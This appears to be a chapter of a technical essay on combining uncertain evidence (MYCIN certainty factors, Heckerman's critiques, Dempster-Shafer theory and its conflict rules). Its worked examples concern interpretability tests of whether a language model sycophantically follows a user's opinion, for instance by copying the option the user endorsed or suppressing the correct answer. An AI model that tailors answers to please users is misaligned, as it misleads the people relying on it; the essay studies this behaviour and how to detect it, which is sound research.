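When two rules bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN used the parallel formula. If the rules have certainty factors x and y, the combined factor is

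x + y − xy, if both are positive

x + y + xy, if both are negative

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), if one is positive and the other negative

The third line dates from about 1977. Before then, MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. The revised formula divides 0.199 by 0.2 and gives about 0.99.

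The serial formula covers chains, where one piece of evidence supports an intermediate claim and that claim supports H. If the first step has factor y and the second has factor x, the chain as a whole has

x × max(0, y)

When a rule needed several conditions at once, the program multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the lowest factor among the conditions. In Heckerman's example, a rule with a factor of 0.9 concludes "heart attack" from chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient grimaces, which supports chest pain at 0.7, and clutches his throat, which supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The conclusion gets a factor of 0.9 × min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.63.

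Suppose an investigator writes three rules for the running example, one per tool, and gives them factors of 0.33 for the probe, 0.75 for attribution and 0.67 for circuit tracing. The probe and attribution combine to 0.33 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.83. Adding circuit tracing gives 0.83 + 0.67 − 0.56 = 0.944.

The combined certainty factor of 0.94 measures how far the three findings together raise belief in H from its prior level, not the probability of H. MYCIN's developers made the two easy to confuse by pointing out that a certainty factor is close to the probability of the hypothesis when the prior is near zero. Horvitz and Heckerman, in the mid-1980s paper *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the project ended up collecting absolute beliefs from experts and combining them as if they were changes in belief. This can cause large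 errors. For example, a finding that is irrelevant to H leaves H's probability at the prior of 0.2. If an investigator enters that 0.2 as a certainty factor, five irrelevant findings combine to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

### What the number means in terms of probability

Shortliffe and Buchanan did define certainty factors in terms of probability:

CF = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)), if E makes H more probable

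CF = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / p(H), if E makes H less probable

On this definition, a factor of 0.7 means that the evidence removes 70% of the remaining doubt about H. But Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the definition contradicts the formulas. For example, a hypothesis might have a prior of 0.4, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The parallel formula gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order, so it cannot be combining the quantities that the definition describes.

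The conflict also appears without changing the order. In the running example, attribution alone raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.5, which is a factor of 0.375 under the original definition. If the investigator already knows the circuit-tracing result, attribution raises the probability from 0.43 to 0.75, which is a factor of 0.56. The likelihood ratio is 4 in both cases. Computed in isolation, the factors for the three findings are 0.09, 0.375 and 0.29. The parallel formula combines them to 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 under the definition, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.82 for the same findings.

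Heckerman's repair was to keep the formulas' intended properties and drop the definition. The order and grouping of the evidence must not matter, a factor of 0 must change nothing, equal and opposite factors must cancel, and a rule's factor must stay the same whatever else is known. He proved that any quantity with these properties is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio λ. For MYCIN's parallel formula, the matching function is

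CF = (λ − 1)/λ, if λ is at least 1

CF = λ − 1, if λ is below 1

For two favourable findings, the conversion makes 1 − x equal to 1/λ₁ and 1 − y equal to 1/λ₂. Since x + y − xy equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), the combined factor is 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂), which is the certainty factor for the product of the two ratios. The formulas for negative and mixed evidence also match multiplying the ratios. For instance, if the probe fails to recover the opinion, its ratio of 0.25 becomes a factor of −0.75. This cancels attribution's factor of 0.75, just as multiplying 0.25 by attribution's ratio of 4 gives 1.

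The parallel formula is therefore Bayes' theorem for findings that are conditionally independent given H and given not-H. The three factors in the example are converted from the ratios 1.5, 4 and 3, and the combined factor of 0.944 (17/18) corresponds to their product, 18. The investigator still has to supply a prior to get a probability. The same 0.944 gives a probability of 0.15 with a prior of 0.01, 0.82 with the example's prior of 0.2, as before, and 0.95 with a prior of 0.5.

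Even the value 0.944 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Heckerman describes other scales with the same properties, including (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), which turns a likelihood ratio of 18 into 0.89. The philosopher Charles Peirce had proposed a more natural scale in 1878, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. He called it the weight of evidence because independent findings add up on this scale, like weights on a balance.

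Adams had already found in 1976 that much of the MYCIN model could be derived from probability theory with an independence assumption. He also warned against using certainty factors to rank hypotheses. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the original definition, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. Heckerman's version has the same problem, because any measure of change is higher for the hypothesis that changed more.

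### When "not H" covers several cases

MYCIN's developers wanted to avoid naive Bayes's independence assumption, but their formula for combining parallel rules turned out to need a stronger one. Naive Bayes requires pieces of evidence to be independent given each hypothesis, and the MYCIN formula also requires them to be independent given each hypothesis's negation. When there are more than two hypotheses, a negation is a mixture of all the others.

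Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), illustrate this with three closed jars of jelly beans. The first jar holds one white bean and one black, the second holds two white and the third two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again from the same jar. The certainty factor for the rule "if the bean is black, it is the first jar" depends on what has already been drawn. On the first draw, a black bean has a probability of one half if it is the first jar, and also one half on average across the other two. The ratio is 1, so the factor is 0. If the first bean was white, however, the third jar is ruled out, and the second contains no black beans. A black bean on the second draw therefore proves that it is the first jar, so the factor is 1.

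The draws from any one jar are independent, yet the same rule needs a factor of 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, because the first draw changes which jars remain possible under "not the first jar". Heckerman and Horvitz cite a general proof that with three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, the formula's independence assumption is incompatible with updating on several pieces of evidence.

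The running example has only H and not-H, so this result does not formally apply to it. But a model's answer can fail to depend on the user's opinion for different reasons. The model may carry the opinion to its last layers and still choose the answer it would have chosen without it, or it may discard the opinion early. Suppose these two cases are equally common and that, within each, the three tools err independently at the following invented rates.

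| When H is false | Probe | Attribution | Circuit tracing | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion kept but makes no difference | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.110 |
| Opinion discarded early | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.056 |

The average false-alarm rates match the original table, so the three certainty factors still combine to 0.944. But all three tools now give a false alarm together in 5.6% of cases, while the independence assumption predicts 2.4%. The true likelihood ratio is 0.432/0.0555, or about 7.8, and the probability of H is 0.66. The error comes entirely from treating two different situations as one, since the tools are no less accurate than before and no two of them share a fault within either situation.

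### Modular rules

The requirement that a rule's factor never changes came from the way programmers used rules in logic. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) distinguishes two properties that earlier writers had conflated. A set of rules has syntactic modularity if the program still runs when someone adds or deletes a rule without rewriting the others. It has semantic modularity if the other rules also remain as valid as before. MYCIN's team designed its rules to be syntactically modular and assumed that this made them semantically modular too.

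Heckerman and Horvitz state semantic modularity as an equation. Let CF(H, E, e) be the change in belief that E should produce when someone already knows e. Then the rule is modular if

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, nothing)

for every e that might be known. The jelly beans violate this equation, since the factor is 1 when e is a white bean and 0 when e is nothing.

In his later article, Heckerman follows Judea Pearl in splitting modularity into two principles. Detachment means that once E is established, we can conclude H no matter how we learned E. Locality means that we can conclude H no matter what else we know. Logical rules satisfy both. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't meet, no matter how we measured them or what else we know about them.

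Interpretability has a few rules like this. In the language models described earlier, attention only gathers information from earlier positions, so a token that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. An investigator can apply that rule without looking at any probe or circuit. But the strength of the rule "if the probe recovers the opinion, H is more likely" depends on why the probe succeeded.

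Heckerman explains the difference by what an uncertain rule leaves out. A burglary doesn't always set off an alarm, because a wire may be cut or a battery flat. A single probability summarises all these hidden conditions, so anyone who later learns about one of them has information that the probability doesn't include. Similarly, the probe's false-alarm rate of 0.6 averages over models whose activations would reveal the opinion for many different reasons, and a further experiment can show which reason applies.

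### Burglars, earthquakes and random networks

In Heckerman's main example, Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson likes practical jokes, so Holmes also asks Mrs Gibbons, who confirms it. A small rule base assigns a certainty factor of 0.5 to Watson's call as evidence of the alarm, 0.9 to Mrs Gibbons's call, and 0.99 to the alarm as evidence of a burglary. The two calls combine to give 0.95 for the alarm, and multiplying by the alarm's own factor gives 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 for a burglary.

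So far the method works well, and in one respect it beats naive Bayes. Both calls depend on whether the alarm rang, so they are not independent given a burglary, as naive Bayes would require. The method accounts for this dependence with the intermediate claim "the alarm rang". Interpretability researchers could do the same. If several probes and autoencoder features all support an intermediate claim that the model represents the opinion, and that claim supports H with a factor of 0.33, then adding more probes cannot raise their combined support for H above 0.33.

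Then Holmes remembers that earthquakes can trigger the alarm, and a radio newscast reports one. The rule base now has two more rules, from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). Multiplying along the chain from the newscast to a burglary gives 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. Under these rules, the newscast is strong evidence of a burglary, but it should make Holmes less worried about one.

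Heckerman also assigns a full set of probabilities to the story, so we can calculate the right answer. The prior probability of a burglary is 0.01%. After the two calls, the probability that the alarm rang is 17% and the probability of a burglary is 0.16%. After the newscast, the probability that the alarm rang rises to 73%, but the probability of a burglary drops to 0.06%. The earthquake explains away the alarm, so the ringing is weaker evidence of a burglary. This violates detachment, because the effect of believing that the alarm rang depends on where that belief came from.

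Pearl distinguishes diagnostic inferences, which run from an effect to its cause, from predictive ones, which run from a cause to its effect. Holmes may follow one diagnostic inference with another, as when the calls suggest an alarm and the alarm suggests a burglary. But he may not follow a predictive inference with a diagnostic one. If an earthquake is his reason for believing that the alarm rang, that belief should not raise his suspicion of a burglary.

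A probe result can be explained away in much the same way. In the running example, the opinion may be readable from the model's activations because the model uses it (the burglary), or because its words are so distinctive that almost any network would preserve them (the earthquake). Now the investigator probes randomly weighted networks and gets the same accuracy (the newscast), as happened with BERT and the film reviews. If random networks would produce the finding just as often as models that use the opinion, the probe's likelihood ratio drops to 1. The other two findings still have a combined ratio of 12, and the probability of H falls from 0.82 to 0.75.

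A modular rule base would keep counting the probe at 0.33. It could even repeat Holmes's mistake in full. The result from random networks, which have learned nothing, makes it more likely that the opinion is readable from this model too, and a rule from "the opinion is readable" to H would then raise the investigator's confidence in H.

Adding another rule with a negative factor does not repair the rules. Heckerman considers "if earthquake, then burglary, −0.7". This rule would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary after the newscast even if nobody had telephoned, when his belief should stay the same. The rule violates locality because it is valid only when something else is known. The equivalent for tools would be "if a random network does as well, then H, −0.33". It cancels the probe's factor exactly when the probe has succeeded. But if the investigator has not yet probed the trained model,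 it lowers the probability of H from 0.20 to 0.14 for no good reason.

The only complete repair within the rule format is to write a separate rule for every combination of observations. For one phone call and one newscast, Heckerman and Horvitz need four rules about burglary, with certainty factors of 0.8 (call only), 0.1 (both), −0.01 (newscast only) and −0.05 (neither). If the radio is garbled and Holmes has to infer the news from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. That brings back the problem of too many numbers, which certainty factors were supposed to solve.

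### Three reports from one source

In Heckerman's other example, someone hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands of people have died in the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Three independent reports would be strong evidence, but if all three outlets relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add almost nothing. The parallel formula gives the same result in both cases because it ignores where the reports came from. It overcounts evidence when the sources tend to err together, and undercounts their agreement when one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

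Interpretability tools can share a source in the same way. An investigator often uses one set of prompts to train the probe, choose the pairs of answers that attribution compares, and supply the corrupted inputs for circuit tracing. Suppose that in every prompt with a stated opinion, the user endorses the first option on the list. The probe may have learned to detect which option is first, the attribution scores may reflect a preference for that option, and the traced path may carry the same preference to the answer. All three findings would then appear even in a model whose answers don't depend on the user's opinion. Because the findings aren't independent, a combined certainty factor of 0.944 would be far too high.

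The problem gets worse with more findings, because the parallel formula approaches 1 quickly even when each factor is small. Buchanan and Shortliffe list this among the certainty-factor model's limitations. An investigator who probes ten neighbouring layers, gets ten successes and writes a rule for each would combine ten factors of 0.33 into 0.98, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 58. That is enough to raise the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.94 on probe evidence alone. But neighbouring layers have nearly the same contents, since each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so the ten successes provide little more evidence than one, which would raise the probability only to 0.27.

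The wording of a rule can have a similar effect. In MYCIN, a rule writer could write "if A or B or C, then D" or split it into three rules. The two versions are logically equivalent, but with a certainty factor of 0.4 for each rule and all three conditions certain, the single rule gives D a factor of 0.4, while the three rules together give it 0.78. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge the discrepancy but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

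### MYCIN's results and the critics' answer

The best defence of certainty factors is that MYCIN gave good advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes two early studies in which specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. Approval was around 75% in both. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and nobody knew what rating a human expert would have received.

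The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), fixed both problems. It collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one from the doctors who had treated the patient, and the rest from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing that any came from a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while five of the nine human prescribers missed at least one.

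With only ten cases, the study cannot show that MYCIN was better than the best faculty member, who scored 62.5%, but it does suggest that the program was about as good as the specialists. Yu and colleagues tested the advice as a whole, so their results do not show whether the certainty factors improved it. They attributed the quality of the advice to detailed, current medical knowledge and to a systematic approach that never overlooked a rare disease.

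A 1979 experiment tested the certainty factors more directly. Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the group, rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran the ten meningitis cases. A two-step scale, for example, left only 0.5 and 1 as positive values.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases where the list of organisms changed | Cases where the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
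| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even the crudest scale left the treatment unchanged in seven cases out of ten. This is reassuring about MYCIN, but it makes good treatment advice weak evidence for the formulas. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so the program could rank the organisms wrongly and still recommend the right drug. Its chains of reasoning were also short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and it needed the parallel formula only for a few key questions. Adams had suggested much the same explanation three years earlier, and predicted that the model would do less well in other fields.

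Pooling interpretability findings looks like one of those fields. The verdict on H rests on three indecisive findings, so it depends almost entirely on the formula for combining them, which MYCIN seldom used. There is also no equivalent of a broad antibiotic to make a wrong verdict harmless.

The other defence is convenience. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, credits part of MYCIN's success to rules that people could understand, use and change one at a time. That made it easier for several experts to contribute and for the program to explain its advice. A laboratory that adds a new tool every few months would want these advantages too.

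Messages the team exchanged in 1976 suggest that the rules were less separate than this implies. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them factors of 0.2 or less, so that several together would cross the program's threshold. He first had to adjust the factors of various rules to suit the threshold and the combining formula. Clancey objected that tuning a rule's factor to improve the system's performance violated the principle that each rule was an independent piece of knowledge. He doubted that anyone could weigh a small fact without knowing its context. Jan Aikins, another member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse.

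Heckerman also objects to the claim that such rules are easy to write. A certainty factor describes how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but people usually find it easier to judge how often a cause produces an effect. Doctors, for example, would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease. How often the disease produces the symptom is also more stable, because how strongly the symptom points to the disease depends on how common the disease and the alternative diagnoses are. For interpretability tools, the corresponding cause-to-effect figures are the hit and false-alarm rates. An investigator can calculate a certainty factor from these two rates, but has to guess it if neither is known.

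The MYCIN team knew about many of these weaknesses early on. In January 1976, Shortliffe wrote a memo that outlined five alternative models and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already performing well. Shortliffe later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman, one of the main critics of the certainty factor model. The paper sets out the model's limits and recommends belief networks, which are graphs of conditional probabilities that show which variables depend directly on which.

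## Dempster-Shafer belief functions

MYCIN's rules attached a number to one hypothesis at a time, but many findings support a group of hypotheses without favouring any one of them. A laboratory stain may narrow an infection down to a family of bacteria, and a patching experiment may narrow a behaviour down to a few layers without isolating the component responsible. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Gordon and Shortliffe recommended a theory designed for such findings. The statistician Arthur Dempster set it out in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

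### Support for a set of hypotheses

The theory starts from a frame Θ, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. For each finding, the investigator writes down a mass function m, which allocates support to subsets of Θ. The masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. The mass m(A) is the support for the set A as a whole, which the finding gives no reason to divide among A's members. Mass on Θ favours no hypothesis over another, so it measures how much the finding leaves open.

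Two sums then describe any set A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one hypothesis with A

The belief in A, written Bel(A), counts only support that implies A. The plausibility of A counts all support that doesn't rule A out, and equals 1 − Bel(not A). If all the support is assigned to single hypotheses, belief and plausibility are equal and behave like an ordinary probability.

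Suppose an investigator knows that a model follows the user's opinion and wants to find where the opinion takes effect. Three candidates remain: attention heads in the early layers (h1), attention heads in the middle layers (h2) and feedforward blocks in the middle layers (h3). Attribution scores are high for attention heads in general, so the investigator assigns a mass of 0.7 to {h1, h2} and the remaining 0.3 to Θ, the set of all three candidates. Patching the residual stream points to the middle layers, but the stream mixes the output of heads and feedforward blocks, so the investigator assigns 0.6 to {h2, h3} and the remaining 0.4 to Θ.

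Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one finding by each mass from the other and assigns each product to the intersection of the two corresponding sets of hypotheses.

| | Patching: 0.6 on {h2, h3} | Patching: 0.4 on Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: 0.7 on {h1, h2} | {h2}: 0.42 | {h1, h2}: 0.28 |
| Attribution: 0.3 on Θ | {h2, h3}: 0.18 | Θ: 0.12 |

The belief in h2 is 0.42, although neither tool singled it out, and its plausibility is 1 because no evidence counts against it. h1 has belief 0 and plausibility 0.40, and h3 has belief 0 and plausibility 0.30.

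Gordon and Shortliffe say the theory's advantage over earlier methods is that it can model this narrowing of the list as evidence accumulates. They also discuss Shafer's point that the theory distinguishes ignorance from equal chances. Before any findings, all the mass is on Θ, and each location has belief 0 and plausibility 1. An investigator who instead gave each location a probability of one third would assign the same numbers as someone who had studied hundreds of models and found each location responsible in a third of them. Similarly, support of 0.7 for {h1, h2} doesn't commit the investigator to 0.3 for h3.

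One practical problem with the frame is that n hypotheses have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for three locations and more than a billion for thirty. A more awkward problem is that exactly one hypothesis must be true, but components of a language model often work together. Gordon and Shortliffe had the same difficulty with patients who have several diseases at once. One solution is to make every combination of diseases a separate hypothesis, but with 600 diseases the frame then has 2⁶⁰⁰ members. An investigator could do this for a short list of broad regions, since three locations have only seven non-empty combinations, but hardly for a list of individual heads.

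### What happens to conflict

The two findings above are compatible. Now suppose circuit tracing puts 0.8 on {h1} and leaves 0.2 on Θ. This set has nothing in common with {h2} or {h2, h3}, so the products 0.8 × 0.42 and 0.8 × 0.18 have nowhere to go. Their sum, 0.48, is the conflict K. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest:

m(A) = (the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose common part is A) / (1 − K)

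Belief in h1 becomes 0.8 × (0.28 + 0.12)/0.52, or 0.62. Belief in h2 falls from 0.42 to 0.16, and its plausibility falls from 1 to 0.38. The investigator can combine the findings in any order and get the same result.

### The three findings about H

In the running example, the frame Θ contains only H and not H. The probe assigns a mass of 1/3 to H, attribution 3/4 and circuit tracing 2/3, and each assigns the rest to Θ. There is no conflict because none of them assigns mass to not H. The combined mass on Θ is 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/18, so the belief in H is 17/18, or about 0.944, and its plausibility is 1.

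This is the certainty-factor formula again. Gordon and Shortliffe show that Dempster's rule reduces to it when all the findings support the same hypothesis, and they trace this case to Jakob Bernoulli's work of 1713.

To get a probability, the investigator can enter the prior as a fourth mass function, with 0.2 on H and 0.8 on not H. The products that survive are 0.2 for H and 0.8 × 1/18 = 0.044 for not H, and rescaling them gives H a probability of 0.2/0.244 = 0.82. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. A mass of s on H gives H a plausibility of 1 and not H a plausibility of 1 − s, and for these three findings the ratio of the two equals the likelihood ratio. Apart from rescaling, Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of single hypotheses, so it multiplies the ratios too. The conflict, K, is 0.76 here because strong evidence for H is combined with a low prior, so a high K is not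 a reliable sign that something has gone wrong.

Since the multiplication is the same, the theory also needs much the same assumption. Dempster's rule is valid only for distinct pieces of evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, takes this to mean roughly that no elementary item of evidence is counted twice. Dempster found the idea hard to define in practice, but he gave the opinions of people who draw on overlapping experiences as an example of evidence that is not distinct. Attribution scores and circuits computed from the same gradients seem to be another example.

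*Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* (Xu and Smets, 2013) measures how much a verdict depends on each finding by the change in belief when that finding is left out. By this measure, the verdict here depends most on attribution, without which the belief in H falls from 0.944 to 0.78. It falls to 0.83 without circuit tracing and to 0.92 without the probe.

The theory gives different results from certainty factors when findings disagree. Suppose a further finding counts against H with strength 0.5, putting a mass of 0.5 on not H and 0.5 on Θ. The conflict is 0.944 × 0.5 = 0.472, and after scaling, 0.895 of the mass is on H, 0.053 on not H and 0.053 on Θ. The belief in H is therefore 0.895 and its plausibility 0.947. MYCIN's formula gives a single number, (0.944 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.889.

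Gordon and Shortliffe prefer Dempster's version because equal evidence for and against a claim is different from no evidence. For instance, a high attribution score and a failed probe have certainty factors of 0.75 and −0.75, which cancel to 0. Dempster's rule gives H a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.57, compared with 0 and 1 before either finding. This difference is useful to report, but the probability of H stays at its prior of 0.2 under both methods. In the case with the contrary finding, the ratio of plausibilities is 0.947/0.105 = 9, which is also the likelihood ratio that corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.889, so both methods put H at 0.69.

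### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which discarding the conflict seems to produce nonsense. His example had two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, but it works equally well with two interpretability tools and three rival mechanisms for sycophancy. The model might copy the option the user endorsed, retrieve the correct answer and then suppress it, or misread the user's opinion as a fact stated in the question. In this version, attribution assigns 0.99 to copying and 0.01 to misreading, while patching assigns 0.99 to suppression and 0.01 to misreading.

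Copying and suppression each get 0.99 from one tool and 0 from the other, so every product that involves them counts as conflict, and the total conflict K is 0.9999. The only product left is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for misreading, and dividing it by 1 − K gives 1. Dempster's rule therefore assigns a belief of 1 to the hypothesis that the model misreads the opinion, although each tool assigned it only 0.01.

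Ordinary multiplication of probabilities gives the same result, since a hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever other evidence is added. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, point out that replacing the zeros with small non-zero values partly relieves the problem. The improvement is large in this case. If each tool assigns 0.001 to the mechanism it had excluded and 0.989 to the one it supports most, the probability of misreading drops from 1 to 0.05 and the other two hypotheses get 0.48 each.

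A common reply to Zadeh is to discount unreliable sources before combining them. With a discount rate α, the investigator multiplies every mass by 1 − α and adds α to the mass on Θ. A rate of 0 leaves the finding unchanged, while a rate of 1 moves all its mass to Θ, so it has no effect on the combined result.

Philippe Smets, who developed a variant called the transferable belief model, proposed a different remedy. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that he treated the frame as an open world, in which the true answer may be missing from the list, and left the conflict on the empty set without scaling up the rest. Ronald Yager moved the conflict to Θ instead. A disjunctive rule gives each product to the union of the two sets and assumes only that at least one source is reliable.

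| Treatment | Copying | Suppression | Misreading | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Both tools discounted by 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on Θ |
| Smets's open world | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on Θ |
| Disjunctive rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on copying or suppression, 0.02 on the other pairs |

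The disjunctive result is probably closest to what a sensible investigator would conclude, which is that the mechanism is copying or suppression and that one of the tools is wrong. But the disjunctive rule assigns far too little belief when findings agree. For the three findings about H, it gives a belief of 1/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.17, less than any one of them gives alone.

Smets's proposal suits a list of mechanisms, because nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. It is less helpful for H, because the answer either depends on the opinion or doesn't, and no third possibility can explain the conflict. Entering the prior of 0.2 under his rule would leave 0.76 on the empty set, even though nothing is missing from the frame.

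A third defence is that the inputs are at fault. Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the odd result came from how Zadeh had modelled the situation, according to *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst. The tutorial rebuilds the example as a small belief network, and Dempster's rule then gives the same answer as the disjunctive rule. Denœux is sympathetic to this defence, arguing that nearly all real evidence is inconclusive, so a mass function should keep at least a little mass on Θ.

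Supporters of the rival Dezert–Smarandache theory were not satisfied. *DSmT* objects that Zadeh stipulated two fully reliable doctors, and that sources can conflict without being unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when there is prior information about reliability, but not as a way to fix a bad result after it appears.

That last objection is reasonable, and an investigator can address it by first measuring how well the tools perform on test models. Zadeh's zeros are harder to defend, because no interpretability tool is good enough to justify giving a rival mechanism a probability of exactly 0. An honest reading of the evidence should therefore never produce his inputs.

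Discounting the masses of 1/3, 3/4 and 2/3 for false alarms would count the same errors twice, because the likelihood ratios they come from already allow for false alarms. A discount makes sense for a separate concern, such as whether rates measured on models with planted behaviours carry over to ordinary models. With a discount rate of 0.2 for each tool, the belief in H falls from 0.944 to 0.86 and the probability of H from 0.82 to 0.65.

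Some problem cases involve little conflict. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) discusses one due to Jean Dezert. Suppose one tool puts 0.6 on copying and 0.4 on {copying, suppression}, while another puts 0.5 on {copying, suppression}, 0.4 on misreading and 0.1 on Θ. Dempster's rule returns exactly the first tool's masses, as if the second tool had found nothing. The same happens however much mass the second tool puts on misreading.

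Aragão and Alcântara consider this a basic flaw because the two sources are supposed to be equally reliable. However, the second tool distinguishes only misreading from the rest, and the first tool's mass assignment rules misreading out entirely. If the first tool keeps a tenth of its mass on Θ, misreading gets 0.06. As in Zadeh's example, most of the problem comes from ruling out a hypothesis with certainty.

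### Recent methods for conflicting sources

In *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the remedies for conflicting evidence into those that change the combination rule and those that reweight the sources before combining them. They think existing methods of both kinds rely too much on comparing sources within a single case, where a reliable source that happens to disagree looks the same as an unreliable one.

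Their own method learns weights from past cases. Whenever the combined verdict is wrong, it scores each source by how much that source moved the verdict towards or away from the truth. It keeps separate scores for different groups of similar cases, because a source's reliability can vary between settings. For a new case, it favours a weighted consensus when conflict is low and preserves more uncertainty when conflict is high.

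Li and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets from fields such as biology and medicine, with decision trees as the sources. Its average F1 score was 85.78 out of 100, and it outperformed eight other Dempster-Shafer methods and three standard machine-learning methods. The learned weights contributed more than any other component. The method needs many past cases with known answers to learn from, so the results are encouraging for anyone with a large collection of planted-behaviour models.

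Other researchers have applied the theory directly to AI systems. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies it to language models that look up documents before answering. It turns each retrieved passage into support for candidate answers, merges differently worded versions of the same answer, and combines the support with a rule that can move some or all of the conflict to uncertainty, as Yager's does. Depending on the result, the model answers directly, answers while acknowledging the conflict, or declines to answer. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the theory to detect when models that process both images and text go wrong. Neither paper combines findings from interpretability tools, but a method that did could easily borrow the idea of declining to give a verdict when the tools conflict.

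### Belief as the probability of a proof

Belief and plausibility are calculated without a prior, so they are not the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. In the running example, the belief in H is 0.944 and its plausibility is 1, but the Bayesian probability of H is 0.82.

Brodzik and Enders found a similar mismatch without any missing prior. They combined two partial descriptions of a single probability distribution over three outcomes, a, b and c. The first assigns at least 1/4 to a and at least 1/2 to {b, c}, leaving the remaining 1/4 open. The second assigns exactly 1/2 to {a, b} and exactly 1/2 to c. Together they imply that b has a probability of at most 1/4, yet Dempster's rule puts it between 2/7 and 3/7, entirely above that limit. The example is a somewhat unfair test of the rule, since two descriptions of one distribution are hardly distinct pieces of evidence.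 It is still a good reason not to enter known probabilities, such as how common a mechanism is among models, as if they were findings.

Judea Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, interprets belief as the "probability of provability". On this reading, a mass of 3/4 from attribution means that the finding has a 3/4 chance of being a sound proof of H and otherwise establishes nothing. The belief of 0.944 is then the probability that at least one of the three proofs is sound. This differs from the probability that H is true, because a claim can be true without a proof, and a prior against H makes any apparent proof of H less likely to be sound.

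Pearl's main counterexample is the three prisoners puzzle. One of the prisoners A, B and C will be executed, each with probability 1/3. A asks an honest guard to name one of the other two who will be spared, and the guard names B. If A is the victim, the guard could name either B or C, and names B with probability q. Given the guard's answer, A's probability of execution is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 if the guard chooses at random, and anything from 0 to 1/2 if q is unknown.

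Dempster's rule combines the prior with the information that B is safe, and gives A a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2. The interval between them has no width, even though nobody knows how the guard chooses. An investigator could make the same mistake with an automated tool that reports one location it has ruled out, if nobody knows how that location is selected.

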